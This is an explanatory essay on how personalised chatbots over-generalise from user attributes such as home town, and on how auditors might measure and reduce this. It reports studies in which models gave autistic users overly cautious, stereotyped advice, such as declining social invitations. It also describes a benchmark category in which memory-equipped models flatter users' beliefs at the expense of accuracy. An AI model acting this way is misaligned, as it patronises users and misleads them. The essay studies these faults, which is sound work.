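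Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both the constructed prompts and the field study, so a difference in model generation can't explain the contrast over *Black Panther*. It must come from the prompts and from what surrounded the model.

### The product around the model

In the field study, 162 of the 400 ChatGPT users had no saved memories, so the model had little account information to tailor an answer to. Others had detailed entries about their health, friends or children. A constructed prompt always puts an attribute next to the request, whereas a product may store it, leave it out or place it among dozens of other facts. The attribute's position matters too, since a 2025 study by Neumann and others, cited by Weeber and colleagues, measured more bias when the user's attributes were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message.

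Even if the model stays the same, a new memory system that writes longer profiles could make the inputs of ordinary chats more like the constructed prompts, and the small differences seen in 2025 might then grow. An auditor can test for this by sending the same requests with real profiles, used with their owners' consent, and changing one profile entry at a time. In the surf town example, the auditor would replace the town's name with that of an inland town and check whether the exercise plan still includes paddling drills.

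## Finding out how users interpret such statements

When a chatbot tells residents of the surf town that "People in your town live for the surf", an auditor should ask them separately how many residents they think the sentence covers, whether they believe it, and how they feel about a chatbot saying it, because one answer may not predict the others. The nurse who moved there in March may take the sentence to mean that nearly everyone surfs, doubt it, and not mind that the chatbot said it. A surfer may think it's obviously true and still dislike that the chatbot brought up the town.

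### How many people a generic seems to cover

Generics mislead because people accept them on modest evidence but read them as strong claims. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2010 experiment by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman that used invented animals so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Some participants read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. The average estimate was about 95%. Others were first told that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches have purple feathers, then judged whether the same sentence was true. The average percentage at which they called it true was about 70%.

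That 70% is the average of all the levels a person accepted, not the minimum share they required. Someone who called the sentence true at every level, even 10%, would score 50%. Someone who accepted it at 50%, 70% and 90% would score 70%, so a typical score can fit a person who accepts the generic when only half the group has the trait.

Cella and colleagues tested whether the same happens with groups of people. In one study, 213 American adults read about either invented animals or invented peoples on a large island, in sentences such as "Xs sleep under trees". The gap between what participants accepted and what they inferred was about the same for both. But a separate group of participants, who saw no generics, expected people in a group to differ from each other more than animals do. In another study, when only 10% of the group had the trait, participants were 17 percentage points more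 likely to accept a generic about people than one about animals. In the first study, this difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Suppose half the residents of a town surf. A resident might accept "People here surf" as true, while a newcomer might take it to mean that nearly everyone does. An auditor who asks reviewers only whether a generic statement is true can therefore pass a claim that users will read much too broadly. A better question is, "Based on this sentence, how many out of 100 people in this town would you say surf?"

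Generics are also hard to refute. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) gives the example that one boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". Similarly, the nurse can't refute the claim about her town by pointing out that she doesn't surf.

### How a hearer might arrive at a number

Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The Language of Generalization*, explain both the strong readings and the weak requirements with one model. "Some dogs bark" is true if the share of dogs that bark is above zero, and "most dogs bark" if it is above 50%. The model treats "dogs bark" as the same kind of statement, except that the hearer doesn't know the threshold. If p is the share of the group with the trait and θ (theta) is the threshold, the hearer's belief after hearing the generic is

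L(p, θ | generic) ∝ P(p) × P(θ) if p is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Here P(p) is what the hearer already believes about how common the trait is in groups of this kind, and "∝" means "is proportional to". The model treats all thresholds as equally likely. A share of 30% passes every threshold below 30%, and a share of 90% passes every threshold below 90%, so adding up over the thresholds gives

new belief in p ∝ P(p) × p

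The hearer shifts towards higher shares, but how far depends on what they believed before. The table works this out for three invented hearers:

| What the hearer believes about other groups | Average share expected before the generic | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 50% | 67% |
| The trait is absent in 19 groups out of 20 and 95% have it in the other | 5% | 95% |
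| 1% surf in 90% of towns, 5% surf in 9% of towns, and 40% surf in 1% of towns | 2% | 11% |

The second hearer is like someone reading about purple feathers, since colour tends to be much the same within a species. The third knows something about surfing and towns. From the same kind of sentence, the second infers 95% and the third 11%, so the 95% figure should not be applied directly to "People in your town live for the surf". An outsider who knows little about surfing might interpret the sentence more like the first hearer.

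The model also covers when a speaker would use a generic. The speaker compares the hearer's beliefs with and without the sentence, and tends to use it if the true share fits the new beliefs better. With the formula above, that happens when

p / (average share across groups) > 1

This is close to the distinctiveness ratio. If 5% of the town's residents surf and the third hearer expects 1.75% in an average town, the ratio is about 2.9. In the simplest version of the model, the speaker uses the generic with probability 2.9 / (1 + 2.9), or 74%. Although the speaker and hearer both follow the model's rules, the hearer's estimate rises from about 2%, which is too low, to 11%, which is more than twice the true figure.

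The ratio also explains why "Robins lay eggs" sounds true but "Robins are female" sounds odd, although each is true of about half of robins. Many kinds of animal don't lay eggs, but about half the members of nearly every kind are female, so the hearer learns nothing new from the second sentence. "Germans are right-handed", an example from *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025), seems false although most Germans are right-handed. This also fits the model, because most people everywhere are right-handed.

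Tessler and Goodman report that the model closely matches people's judgments of whether generics are true, which mainly tests the speaker's side. Cella and colleagues tested the hearer's side, with mixed results. Participants inferred that a smaller share of a group had a trait when the generic described a dangerous trait, such as carrying a deadly virus, than when it described a neutral one. The model predicts this, because people expect dangerous traits to be rare. A rival theory, in which people confuse how typical a trait seems with how common it is, predicts the opposite. But the model also implies that people should read generics about human groups more cautiously, because they expect more variety in them, and participants did not do so. This may be because the researchers measured expected variety by asking how far people would generalise from three examples, which may not be what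 people draw on when they read a generic.

Other explanations are still possible. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide range of theories about what justifies a sentence such as "Belgians love fries". Some depend on how the trait is distributed across groups, and others on how useful the information is.

Tessler and Goodman apply the same approach to habits. "Mary climbs mountains" can be true if she climbs a few a year, but "John runs" would be an odd description of someone who ran three times last year. A user who reads "you probably surf" likewise has to decide how much surfing counts. Two people who each took two lessons on holiday might disagree about whether the claim fits them. In a survey, an auditor should therefore ask users how often they surf, as well as whether the sentence is true of them.

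Later words can also narrow how a sentence is interpreted. In the model, "Elephants live in Africa" implies that most or all elephants live there, but adding "and Asia" lowers that share. By the same reasoning, "People in your town surf, fish and work at the cannery" should suggest that different residents do different things. Tessler and Goodman did not test this prediction.

### Whether readers believe the claim

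A reader can take a claim to be broad without finding it credible. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) measured both judgements in *Generics in science communication*. They showed 432 people, mostly in Europe and North America, 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each participant saw a third of them as generics ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a third in the past tense, and a third hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it, for example by sharing it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each completed the same task 50 times.

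Across people and models together, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a conclusion applied by 0.36 points compared with the generic, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. Credibility was very slightly higher for the past tense (by 0.05) and lower for hedged claims (by 0.14), so wording that makes a claim sound narrower doesn't necessarily make it less believable.

The groups differed more than the wordings did. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics were from those of the 192 laypeople, defined as people with no more than an undergraduate degree:

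| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Both models rated the generics as broader and more credible than laypeople did, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. When a claim changed from generic to past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings of how widely it applied by about half a point more than laypeople did. An editor with specialist training may therefore think that a small change of wording has fixed a claim when most readers barely notice the change.

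The models' higher ratings may be justified, since the evidence for statins is strong and DeepSeek often cited established findings to support its ratings. But ChatGPT-5 would be a poor substitute for laypeople if an auditor wanted to save money by having a model judge how users will interpret a sentence. Its credibility ratings were a full point higher than laypeople's on a five-point scale.

Participants also chose the best of four ways to report that a treatment worked. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, often on the grounds that it was clear and direct. Many people disliked "might", and one wrote that a conclusion using it "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

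All 18 items were research findings rather than remarks addressed to the reader. Few readers can check a claim about statins against their own lives, but anyone who reads "you probably surf" already knows whether they do. The remark might instead affect what they believe about their neighbours or the chatbot. A resident who doesn't surf may conclude that everyone else in town does, or may trust the tide times less because the same answer wrongly guessed that they surf. Peters and colleagues also acknowledge that their rating of how widely a claim applied mixed how broad the sentence sounded with how broadly the participant thought the finding really held.

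### Worry about stereotypes and about generic answers

Many users want personalised answers to some requests but not others. Besides their field study of people's own chatbots, Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the US, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant saw 20 requests from a set of 60 and marked those for which they would want an answer tailored to them. Participants wanted a tailored answer 66% of the time for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" and 21% of the time for a request to write a short piece of computer code. Travel was the subject for which they wanted tailored answers most often, at 57% of requests.

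Fewer people wanted answers based on race or gender. Black participants wanted their race taken into account for 16.7% of requests and White participants for 11.1%. Women wanted their gender taken into account for 23.0%, and men for 19.9%. Participants also rated two worries from 0 to 10:

| Group | Worry about stereotyped answers | Worry about overly generic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.4 | 6.2 |
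| White | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Women | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Men | 3.6 | 5.3 |

("Generic" here means written for nobody in particular, which has nothing to do with sentences such as "Italians love coffee".)

Black participants and women were more worried about both. Wang and colleagues call this a personalisation double bind, adapting the philosopher Sukaina Hirji's idea of choices in which every option contributes to a person's oppression. A Black woman who turns personalisation on may get answers based on a stereotype of Black women, but if she turns it off, she may get answers written for a typical user who is White and male. In the field study, for example, nearly all ChatGPT users got both Italian and Mexican among their five recommended cuisines, while only four got Ethiopian. A White man has the same choice, but the default answers are more likely to suit him and he has less reason to fear being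 stereotyped.

The survey's wording may have affected the second column. Before the question about generic answers, participants were told that internet users tend to be educated, suburban, wealthy and "Asian or White", and that untailored answers may be aimed at such users. This introduction could have raised worry about generic answers, especially among Black participants, and might help explain why the difference in that column is 1.4 points by race but only 0.4 by gender. It can't explain the larger differences in worry about stereotypes, because that question had no such introduction.

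Users' worries about stereotyping also don't show how chatbots behave, and the field study found few differences in answers by race. The stereotyping half of the dilemma may have been mostly a fear in 2025, but users who turn personalisation off to avoid stereotypes can still get answers that fit them poorly. The dilemma is worst when the only control is an on/off switch, as in one part of the survey. Users would have a better option if they could allow tailoring by their stated tastes but not by race.

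People's choices about such a switch revealed almost none of this. In all four groups, over half said they would turn on each of four kinds of personalisation, and the groups differed little. Privacy was the most common objection in every group, ahead of stereotyping. A company that looked only at its users' settings could conclude that Black and White users feel the same about personalisation.

The chatbot's apparent identity also affected how much personalisation people wanted. Some participants saw a chatbot called Kate with a White woman's face, some saw one called Imani with a Black woman's face, and the rest saw no face. People wanted personalisation for 43.5% of requests with Kate and 40.6% with Imani. Both Black and White participants wanted more tailoring by race when the chatbot's race differed from their own. Wang and colleagues suggest that users may infer from the face who the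 product is for. If so, users might also react differently to "As a local, you probably surf" when the chatbot has a local accent.

### Reactions to personalisation in use

People may approve of personalisation in general and change their minds after seeing it. In the field study, 68% of the ChatGPT users hadn't known that the product kept saved memories about them, including 55% of those who had some. After looking at their memories, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might. Even so, 91% said they would use memory in future. By the end of the study, after they had asked their own chatbots the 13 set questions and seen the answers, only 26% still said so. For Gemini, which drew on search history instead, the figure fell from 92% to 27%.

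This is a very large drop, but it's hard to say what caused it because no comparison group answered the same questions without seeing personalised answers. People might have reacted to a stereotype, a private detail, wrong facts or answers that were no better for being personal. Some may have wanted to restore their old settings, because the study had required everyone to turn personalisation on. The timing suggests that the list of stored facts did not put most people off, since 91% still approved after seeing it.

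People may not do what they say they will. Wang and colleagues asked participants to share their saved memories with the researchers, and offered a random half of them 40 cents to do so. Among those who had any memories, 21% shared them without the payment and 44% with it. Someone who tells a survey that they'll turn memory off might therefore leave it on for a small convenience. An auditor could learn more by counting how many users change the setting in the weeks after an answer mentions their town.

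### Protective or patronising advice

A user who tells a chatbot about a diagnosis may be hoping for tailored advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied the advice autistic users get when they disclose their diagnosis. They wrote everyday dilemmas for each of 12 documented stereotypes of autistic people. In one dilemma, the user is tired and can't decide whether to join coworkers for drinks. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced 345,000 responses.

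The team first confirmed that the advice for each dilemma changed when the user stated the trait ("I have poor social skills") rather than its opposite. Then they replaced these statements with a disclosure of autism and compared the advice with the advice given without it. If the disclosure moved the advice in the same direction as the stated trait, the model was treating an autistic user like someone who had said they had the trait. This is a good test for over-generalisation because it links the change in advice to a particular stereotype.

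For most models, the disclosure had this effect for four of the stereotypes: that autistic people are introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance. The models more often advised autistic users to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and relationships. Petrova (2026) reports in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*, a news report on the study, that one model advised declining a social invitation nearly 75% of the time after the disclosure and about 15% of the time without it.

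Wohn and colleagues then showed the results to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice affirming because it took overstimulation and exhaustion seriously. Others found it patronising and worried that it would discourage people from meeting others or growing. Eugenia Rho, one of the researchers, said in Petrova's report that what one user sees as bias, another could see as personalisation. The question in the paper's title came from a participant reacting to a particularly cold, mechanical answer.

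Because people disagree about the advice, an auditor can't settle whether it is acceptable by averaging their ratings. It would be more useful to report how many people object and why, and to check whether those who want cautious advice could get it by asking. One participant wanted to control how the system used their identity, and that option would suit people on both sides.

The interviewees saw charts and sample answers for many cases at once, whereas a user sees one answer, such as "It's fine to go home and rest", with nothing to compare it to. The interviews therefore show how people judge the pattern once they know about it, not how they would feel about a single answer in an ordinary chat. The test also allowed only two options and gave the diagnosis in a single sentence. Real users might explain which situations they find difficult, and the advice might then depend less on the stereotype.

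### A display of the chatbot's guesses

The earlier study *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a panel beside the chat that used probes to show users what a small open model had inferred about their age, gender, education and social class as they chatted. Users could also change these inferences and see how the answers changed. The 19 people who tried the panel generally liked seeing the inferences and felt more in control, and some used it to uncover biased answers.

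Those results come from a small study of a model that is long out of date. People may also react quite differently to an unlabelled guess in the middle of an answer, such as "As a local, you probably surf", than to a panel where guesses are labelled as guesses.

### Knowledge, surveillance or a guess

The surfer who reads that sentence might think the chatbot knows them, has been watching them, or made a lucky guess from the town's name. The same words could please one user and alarm another who believes the company has tracked their phone to the beach.

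Each reaction is plausible. Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people considered their current location more sensitive than their credit score, medication or sexual orientation. This suggests that users might see such statements as surveillance, although attitudes may have changed since. But people in the 2025 survey wanted personalisation most often for travel, so a mention of their town in an answer about weekend plans might seem normal. A false claim could be unsettling too. One participant in the field study found that nothing in ChatGPT's saved memories about them was true, and added, "I have no idea where it got that from."

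None of the studies described in this section showed people a claim about themselves based on their own town and asked where they thought it came from. An experiment could do this with residents of several towns that have well-known reputations. Some weeks beforehand, the researchers would ask them about a long list of hobbies and habits, including several for which their own town is known. The residents would later ask a test chatbot for weekend ideas, and the software would add one of these remarks at random, or none:

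| Version | Remark (for surfing) |
|---|---|
| About the place | "The north beach is good for surfing." |
| Generic | "People in your town live for the surf." |
| Personal claim | "As a local, you probably surf." |
| Personal claim with its source | "You said you live here, so I'm guessing that you surf." |

The software would also choose at random between a local habit the person has and one they lack. Comparing surfers with non-surfers would confuse the effect of a correct claim with other differences between the two groups, such as age or length of residence. It would also need a large sample, because only 5% of the invented town's residents surf.

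The researchers should first ask an open question, such as "Why do you think the chatbot wrote this?" A list of answers that includes "It has been tracking me" would suggest that idea to participants, so it should come later. The researchers would then ask participants how many out of 100 residents have the habit according to the remark, how many they think really have it, and how they felt when they read the remark. These questions separate how broadly participants read a claim from whether they believe it, which Peters and colleagues couldn't fully do. The software would also record whether participants corrected the remark and whether they used a visible switch to turn off location.

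Each of the four remarks goes to one group of people who have the habit it mentions and one group who don't, and a ninth group gets no remark. Each group needs about 170 people to detect a difference between 40% and 55% of people taking a remark as surveillance, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. The total is about 1,530 people, similar in scale to the survey by Wang and colleagues.

Comparing the last two remarks in the table would show whether stating the source makes people less likely to suspect tracking. Comparing correct and incorrect personal claims would show whether people are more suspicious when a claim is correct. If they are, a developer who improves a chatbot's guesses without explaining them could make users more uneasy.

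The main weakness of this design is that participants might remember the earlier survey and realise that the researchers had passed on their answers. Asking about many habits in the survey and waiting several weeks before the second part would reduce this risk, and a final question could identify participants who made the connection. The researchers would also need consent to link the two parts, and would have to explain afterwards that the remarks were scripted.

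## Reducing over-generalisation while keeping wanted tailoring

A developer could stop a chatbot from producing "As a local, you probably surf" by removing the user's town from everything the model receives. But the chatbot would then have to ask where the user lives before giving tonight's weather. A remedy should count as successful only if it reduces unfounded claims without worsening answers that need the location.

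### A test with two requests

The auditor gives the system a profile containing the surf town, then sends "Any ideas for the weekend?" and "What's the weather tonight?" before and after the change. The auditor counts the weekend answers that state or assume that the user surfs, and the weather answers that give the right town's forecast without first asking where the user lives. The table shows invented results, with each figure based on 1,000 answers.

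| Version of the system | Weekend: answer treats the user as a surfer | Weather: right forecast at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 30% | 96% | |
| Town removed from every request | 1% | 0% | Fails |
| Instruction never to mention the user's location | 11% | 78% | Fails |
| Instruction to use the town for places and conditions, but not to guess hobbies | 6% | 95.5% | Passes |

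The last version passes although its weather score fell slightly, because the auditor decided beforehand to tolerate a fall of up to 3 percentage points. The margin of error for the change is

2 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000 + 0.955 × 0.045 / 1,000) = 0.018

so the true change is probably between a fall of 2.3 points and a rise of 1.3. With 400 answers per figure, the fall could have been as large as 3.4 points, and the remedy would not have passed. Asking only for "no significant difference" would reward small tests, since hardly any remedy looks harmful after 20 answers. The requests should also come in many phrasings, because answers to the same one aren't independent.

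Good weekend ideas depend on the town too. Removing the town cuts the surfing claims to 1%, but the user also loses suggestions for the north beach and everywhere else nearby. The auditor should check that the ideas are still local, and repeat the test with a user who has said they surf, to check that they still get tide times.

### Withholding facts the request doesn't need

In most products, ordinary software assembles the model's input, so a developer can choose which profile facts go with each request without changing the model. The software might include the user's town with questions about weather or restaurants and leave it out of a request to check spelling. The developer could also give the model a tool to look up the location when a request calls for it.

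Leaving the user's location out of the input works very well for requests unrelated to place, since the models that Col and Chan tested almost never named the user's country when the input didn't contain it. It doesn't help with the weekend request, where the input should include the town, or when users mention the town themselves.

The loss in answer quality comes from misjudged requests. If the software wrongly leaves out the town for 4% of weather questions, the weather score falls by nearly 4 points and the remedy fails the test. Questions that depend on a place without naming one are the easiest to misjudge.

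### Telling the model when a fact is relevant

Adding an instruction takes almost as little effort, but its effect is hard to predict. Yan and colleagues told three models to ignore the user's demographics when recommending films. Llama 3 8B's lists of five films then contained 0.3 to 0.4 fewer films associated with a gender, while Mistral 7B's contained 0.1 to 0.3 more. Developers may therefore need to retest an instruction when they switch models.

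Adding an instruction can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to what the instruction says. The same text about demographics raised Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 63.4% to 73.4%, which the team attributes to the change in prompt format. An auditor should compare the model's output under an instruction with its output under no instruction and under an unrelated instruction of similar length.

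Yan and colleagues used a blanket instruction. The instruction that passes in the invented example is narrower, since it permits one use of the town and rules out another. A narrow instruction is less likely to spoil the weather answer, but the developer has to anticipate each unwanted inference, because a rule about hobbies doesn't cover inferences about income.

### Developers' written rules

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Under the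 value of honesty, models should be truthful about what they are uncertain about, and telling a user "You probably surf" when the model knows only their town fits badly with that.

Much of this is an aim. OpenAI wrote of an earlier version that most of the Spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override, within limits set by firmer platform-level rules. Another earlier version, reposted on the Chinese developer site CSDN, is stricter about OpenAI's own products and says that personalisation and localisation there should never override principles that rank above a guideline. This would stop the surfing remark only if one of those higher principles already ruled it out.

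The Spec is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI's Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it "a north star" and present tests of how closely models follow it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October update.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The weekend request is a difficult case because the town is relevant but the hobby it suggests is not.

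Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should adapt its answers when there are signs that a user is a minor, but should avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect or inconclusive information. An auditor could apply the same standard to other attributes, though the passage covers only age.

### Filtering saved memories

Products with memory usually search a store of past conversations and put what they find in the prompt. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology built *OP-Bench* in January 2026 to measure what goes wrong when a model uses too much of it. They call this over-personalisation and divide it into three types:

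- Irrelevance: the answer brings in memories or profile facts that the request doesn't call for.
- Sycophancy: the answer agrees with the user's beliefs, values or false memories at the expense of accuracy.
- Repetition: answers to different questions keep using the same memories and come out nearly alike.

Only the first is close to over-generalisation, and even there the remembered fact may be true. Some of its questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, as when a keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others, called baiting questions, look related but aren't. For example, a software engineer asks for fun things to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew, and a model that relies too much on its memories might suggest coding.

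The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users, whose histories come from LoCoMo, an existing collection of long conversations. The team tested six models without memory and with five memory systems. The simplest system, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), looks up stored text that resembles the request. Most of the others also summarise the user or organise the memories. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini. The first two columns are scores from 0 to 100 for avoiding unnecessary personal references, and the last measures how well the system answers questions about what the user said earlier.

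| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Recall on LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 34.1 |
| LDAgent | 41.6 | 41.4 | 10.1 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 11.6 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 34.7 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 44.1 |

Better recall doesn't fully explain over-personalisation. MemU recalled facts about as well as RAG but scored far lower for restraint, and Mem0 and LDAgent did worse than RAG on both. MemOS was the only system whose extra intrusions came with clearly better recall.

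Memory lowered the models' overall scores, averaged across all three types, by 26% to 61%. The 26% figure is partly an artefact, because the published averages weight the three types equally for some models and by number of questions for others. With equal weights for every model, the smallest drop is about 32%.

These figures also overstate how often the fault would occur in ordinary use, because the team started with 10,000 candidate questions and kept only those for which reviewers judged the answer with memory inappropriate compared with the answer without it. The benchmark is still useful for comparing systems.

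The team traced the fault to two steps. First, the memory systems almost always return something. They supplied up to five memories per question, even when none was close in meaning to the question. Second, the model gave those memories too much weight. Attention determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. In Qwen3-8B, words from memories received on average more than twice as much attention as words from the user's request, after adjusting for the memories' greater length. High attention doesn't prove that a word changed the answer, but the scores without memory also suggest that the memories had too much influence.

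The prompt probably also contributed. It told the model to act as the user's friend and to use memories "when relevant" to make the answer "personalized and engaging". This wording plainly favours personal answers, although the team considers it neutral. The results show that "when relevant" gives little protection.

Filtering out memories that aren't similar enough to the request fails on baiting questions, for which MemU retrieved memories with a similarity of around 80%. The team instead proposed Self-ReCheck, in which a language model reads the request and the retrieved memories, then passes on only the memories that help answer the request. If none help, the chatbot gets a note that there is no relevant context.

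On Qwen3-8B, Self-ReCheck raised the restraint scores of the five memory systems by an average of 29%, from roughly 39 to 50. The model scored 73.8 without memory, so the filter closed about a third of the gap. Recall improved by 3%, perhaps because the model had less irrelevant text to process. By these figures, the filter improves restraint without reducing recall, but it requires at least one more model call per message.

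A revised version of the paper is less optimistic. It drops Self-ReCheck, compares five existing methods and reports that they trade off against personalisation. The table shows four of them with GPT-4o mini:

| Method | Mem0: unrelated | Mem0: baiting | RAG: unrelated | RAG: baiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 46.2 | 77.6 | 59.0 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 83.6 | 65.4 | 76.6 | 52.8 |
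| Model critiques itself | 48.1 | 41.6 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Worked examples of reasoning about relevance | 88.7 | 70.0 | 74.6 | 50.0 |
| Filter that extracts relevant passages (MARAG) | 85.3 | 68.6 | 81.0 | 54.0 |

With Mem0, a reminder worked nearly as well as the filter and needs no extra call, so it makes sense for developers to try it first. With RAG, every method worsened results on the baiting questions, so a remedy that works with one memory system can do harm with another.

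Filters of this kind would not reliably fix the weekend request. They should keep the memory that the user lives in the surf town, because it helps answer the question, but the model could still infer from it that the user surfs. A filter is more useful for removing an irrelevant memory, such as one of the user asking about a wetsuit for a cousin.

### Asking, or wording the inference as a guess

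A chatbot can ask instead of assuming, and OpenAI has described clarifying "assumptions and uncertain details" as part of working out what a user wants. If 5% of residents surf, "Do you surf?" costs 95 people in every hundred an extra turn to help five. The expected information from a yes-or-no question, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a "yes". At 5% this is 0.29 bits. "Would you rather be outdoors?" gives a full bit if residents are evenly split, and it doesn't depend on what the town is known for. For the weather, a chatbot that already has the town should just answer, because a remedy that makes it ask everyone where they live fails the second half of the test.

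Presenting the inference as a guess and stating its source makes it easier to correct, but the inference is still wrong for 95% of residents. Careful wording in the introduction also has no effect on assumptions the model doesn't state, such as those behind an exercise plan full of paddling drills.

### Changing the model's internal activity

A developer with access to the model's internals can try to remove the assumption before it reaches the answer. Yan and colleagues first looked for where cues about race, gender and age take effect. They ran a conversation containing cues and saved the model's activity at one layer, at the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins. Then they ran the matching neutral conversation, swapped in the saved activity at that layer, and checked how far the probabilities for the next word moved towards those of the first conversation:

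share carried by the layer = 1 − (distance after the swap / distance before the swap)

A share of 1 means the swap alone reproduces the cue's effect on the next word, and 0 means it does nothing. The layers with the highest shares differed between models and attributes. A high share shows that a layer's activity is enough to shift the next word, but the same information may also be present elsewhere.

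The intervention used only the top few layers. It removed the signal d for one attribute with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

At α = 1, this is the removal described earlier. At α = 5, the highest strength tested, it reverses the part of the activity along d and makes it four times as large, which pushes the model's output away from the cue instead of only removing the cue's effect. The table shows changes in the number of associated films per list of five for three of the clearest cases, each in conversations with cues for two attributes.

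| Model and signal removed | α = 1 | Best strength | Films associated with the other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, gender | −0.05 | −0.85 (α = 5) | Race: +0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, race | −0.30 | −0.65 (α = 4) | Age: −0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, race | −0.09 | −0.15 (α = 2) | Gender: +0.01 |

Mistral's result depends almost entirely on overshooting. The team picked the best strength for each case after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. Even at the best strengths, stereotyped films became significantly rarer in only seven of 18 cases. On Llama, the plain instruction to ignore demographics often worked better.

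The side effects grew with the strength, α. The new film lists overlapped with the originals by 76% to 89% at α = 1, but by only 39% to 59% at α = 5. Nobody asked users whether the replacements were good. In Qwen3-8B, removing the gender signal from conversations that also had age cues reduced the age-associated films more than the gender-associated ones. That model also lost up to 2.8 percentage points on the knowledge test (14 of 500 questions), while the other two models' scores changed by at most 0.6 points.

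Yan and colleagues see the method as a way to study causes, not as ready for use in products. They didn't test location, and a surf town would be a harder case than race or gender because the weather answer depends on the place. The developer would have to find a signal for "surfer" that is separate from the signal for the town. Neplenbroek and colleagues' attempt to steer models towards having no information about the user also mostly failed.

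### Retraining

Retraining is slow and expensive, and it can change any part of a model's behaviour, so the developer has to repeat every earlier test. But it could teach the model a general habit that no list of instructions covers. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models learn the principles in the Spec.

Col and Chan made the one direct attempt to reduce over-generalisation from location, and it left the leakage rate practically unchanged. Their examples all taught the model to ignore the country, so if the training had worked, the model might also have ignored location when asked about the weather. A better training set would have one half where the right answer is the same for every town and another where it must change with the town. Weekend requests belong in the second half, with answers that name local places without attributing hobbies to the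 user. The auditor should test the model on towns and phrasings left out of the training set, since it may learn only to avoid the error for one particular town.

### When ignoring differences serves people badly

All of these remedies can go too far. Yan and colleagues warn that removing the age signal could take away films suited to a child along with the stereotypes. A system that never used a person's group would also get some facts wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, a 2025 study by Angelina Wang and colleagues, gives the example of the US military draft, which by law applies to men and not to women, so a model that gave both the same answer would misinform one of them.

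The study tested ten models on about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. One score measured how often a model distinguished between groups when it should. Another measured how often the model was right when it did distinguish between them. These scores correspond roughly to the weather and weekend requests. The researchers found that difference awareness was a separate dimension of fairness and that existing ways of reducing bias could reduce it. A developer who measures only stereotypes could therefore make a model worse while recording an improvement.

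The study also separates factual differences from correlations. In the surf town, the local emergency number is the same for the surfer, the nurse and the retired bus driver, so knowing the town is enough to give the right number, whereas surfing is only correlated with living there.

Some correlations are still worth acting on. Suppose that a disease affects 2% of people with a certain ancestry and 0.2% of everyone else, and that early treatment works well. If a model could never use a trait that most of a group lacks, it couldn't suggest screening to a user who had stated that ancestry, even though screening could save their life. Telling these users "You probably have this disease" would be wrong for 98% of them, but the model can accurately say "This disease is more common in people with your ancestry, so ask your doctor about a test", which would still help the 2% who have it.
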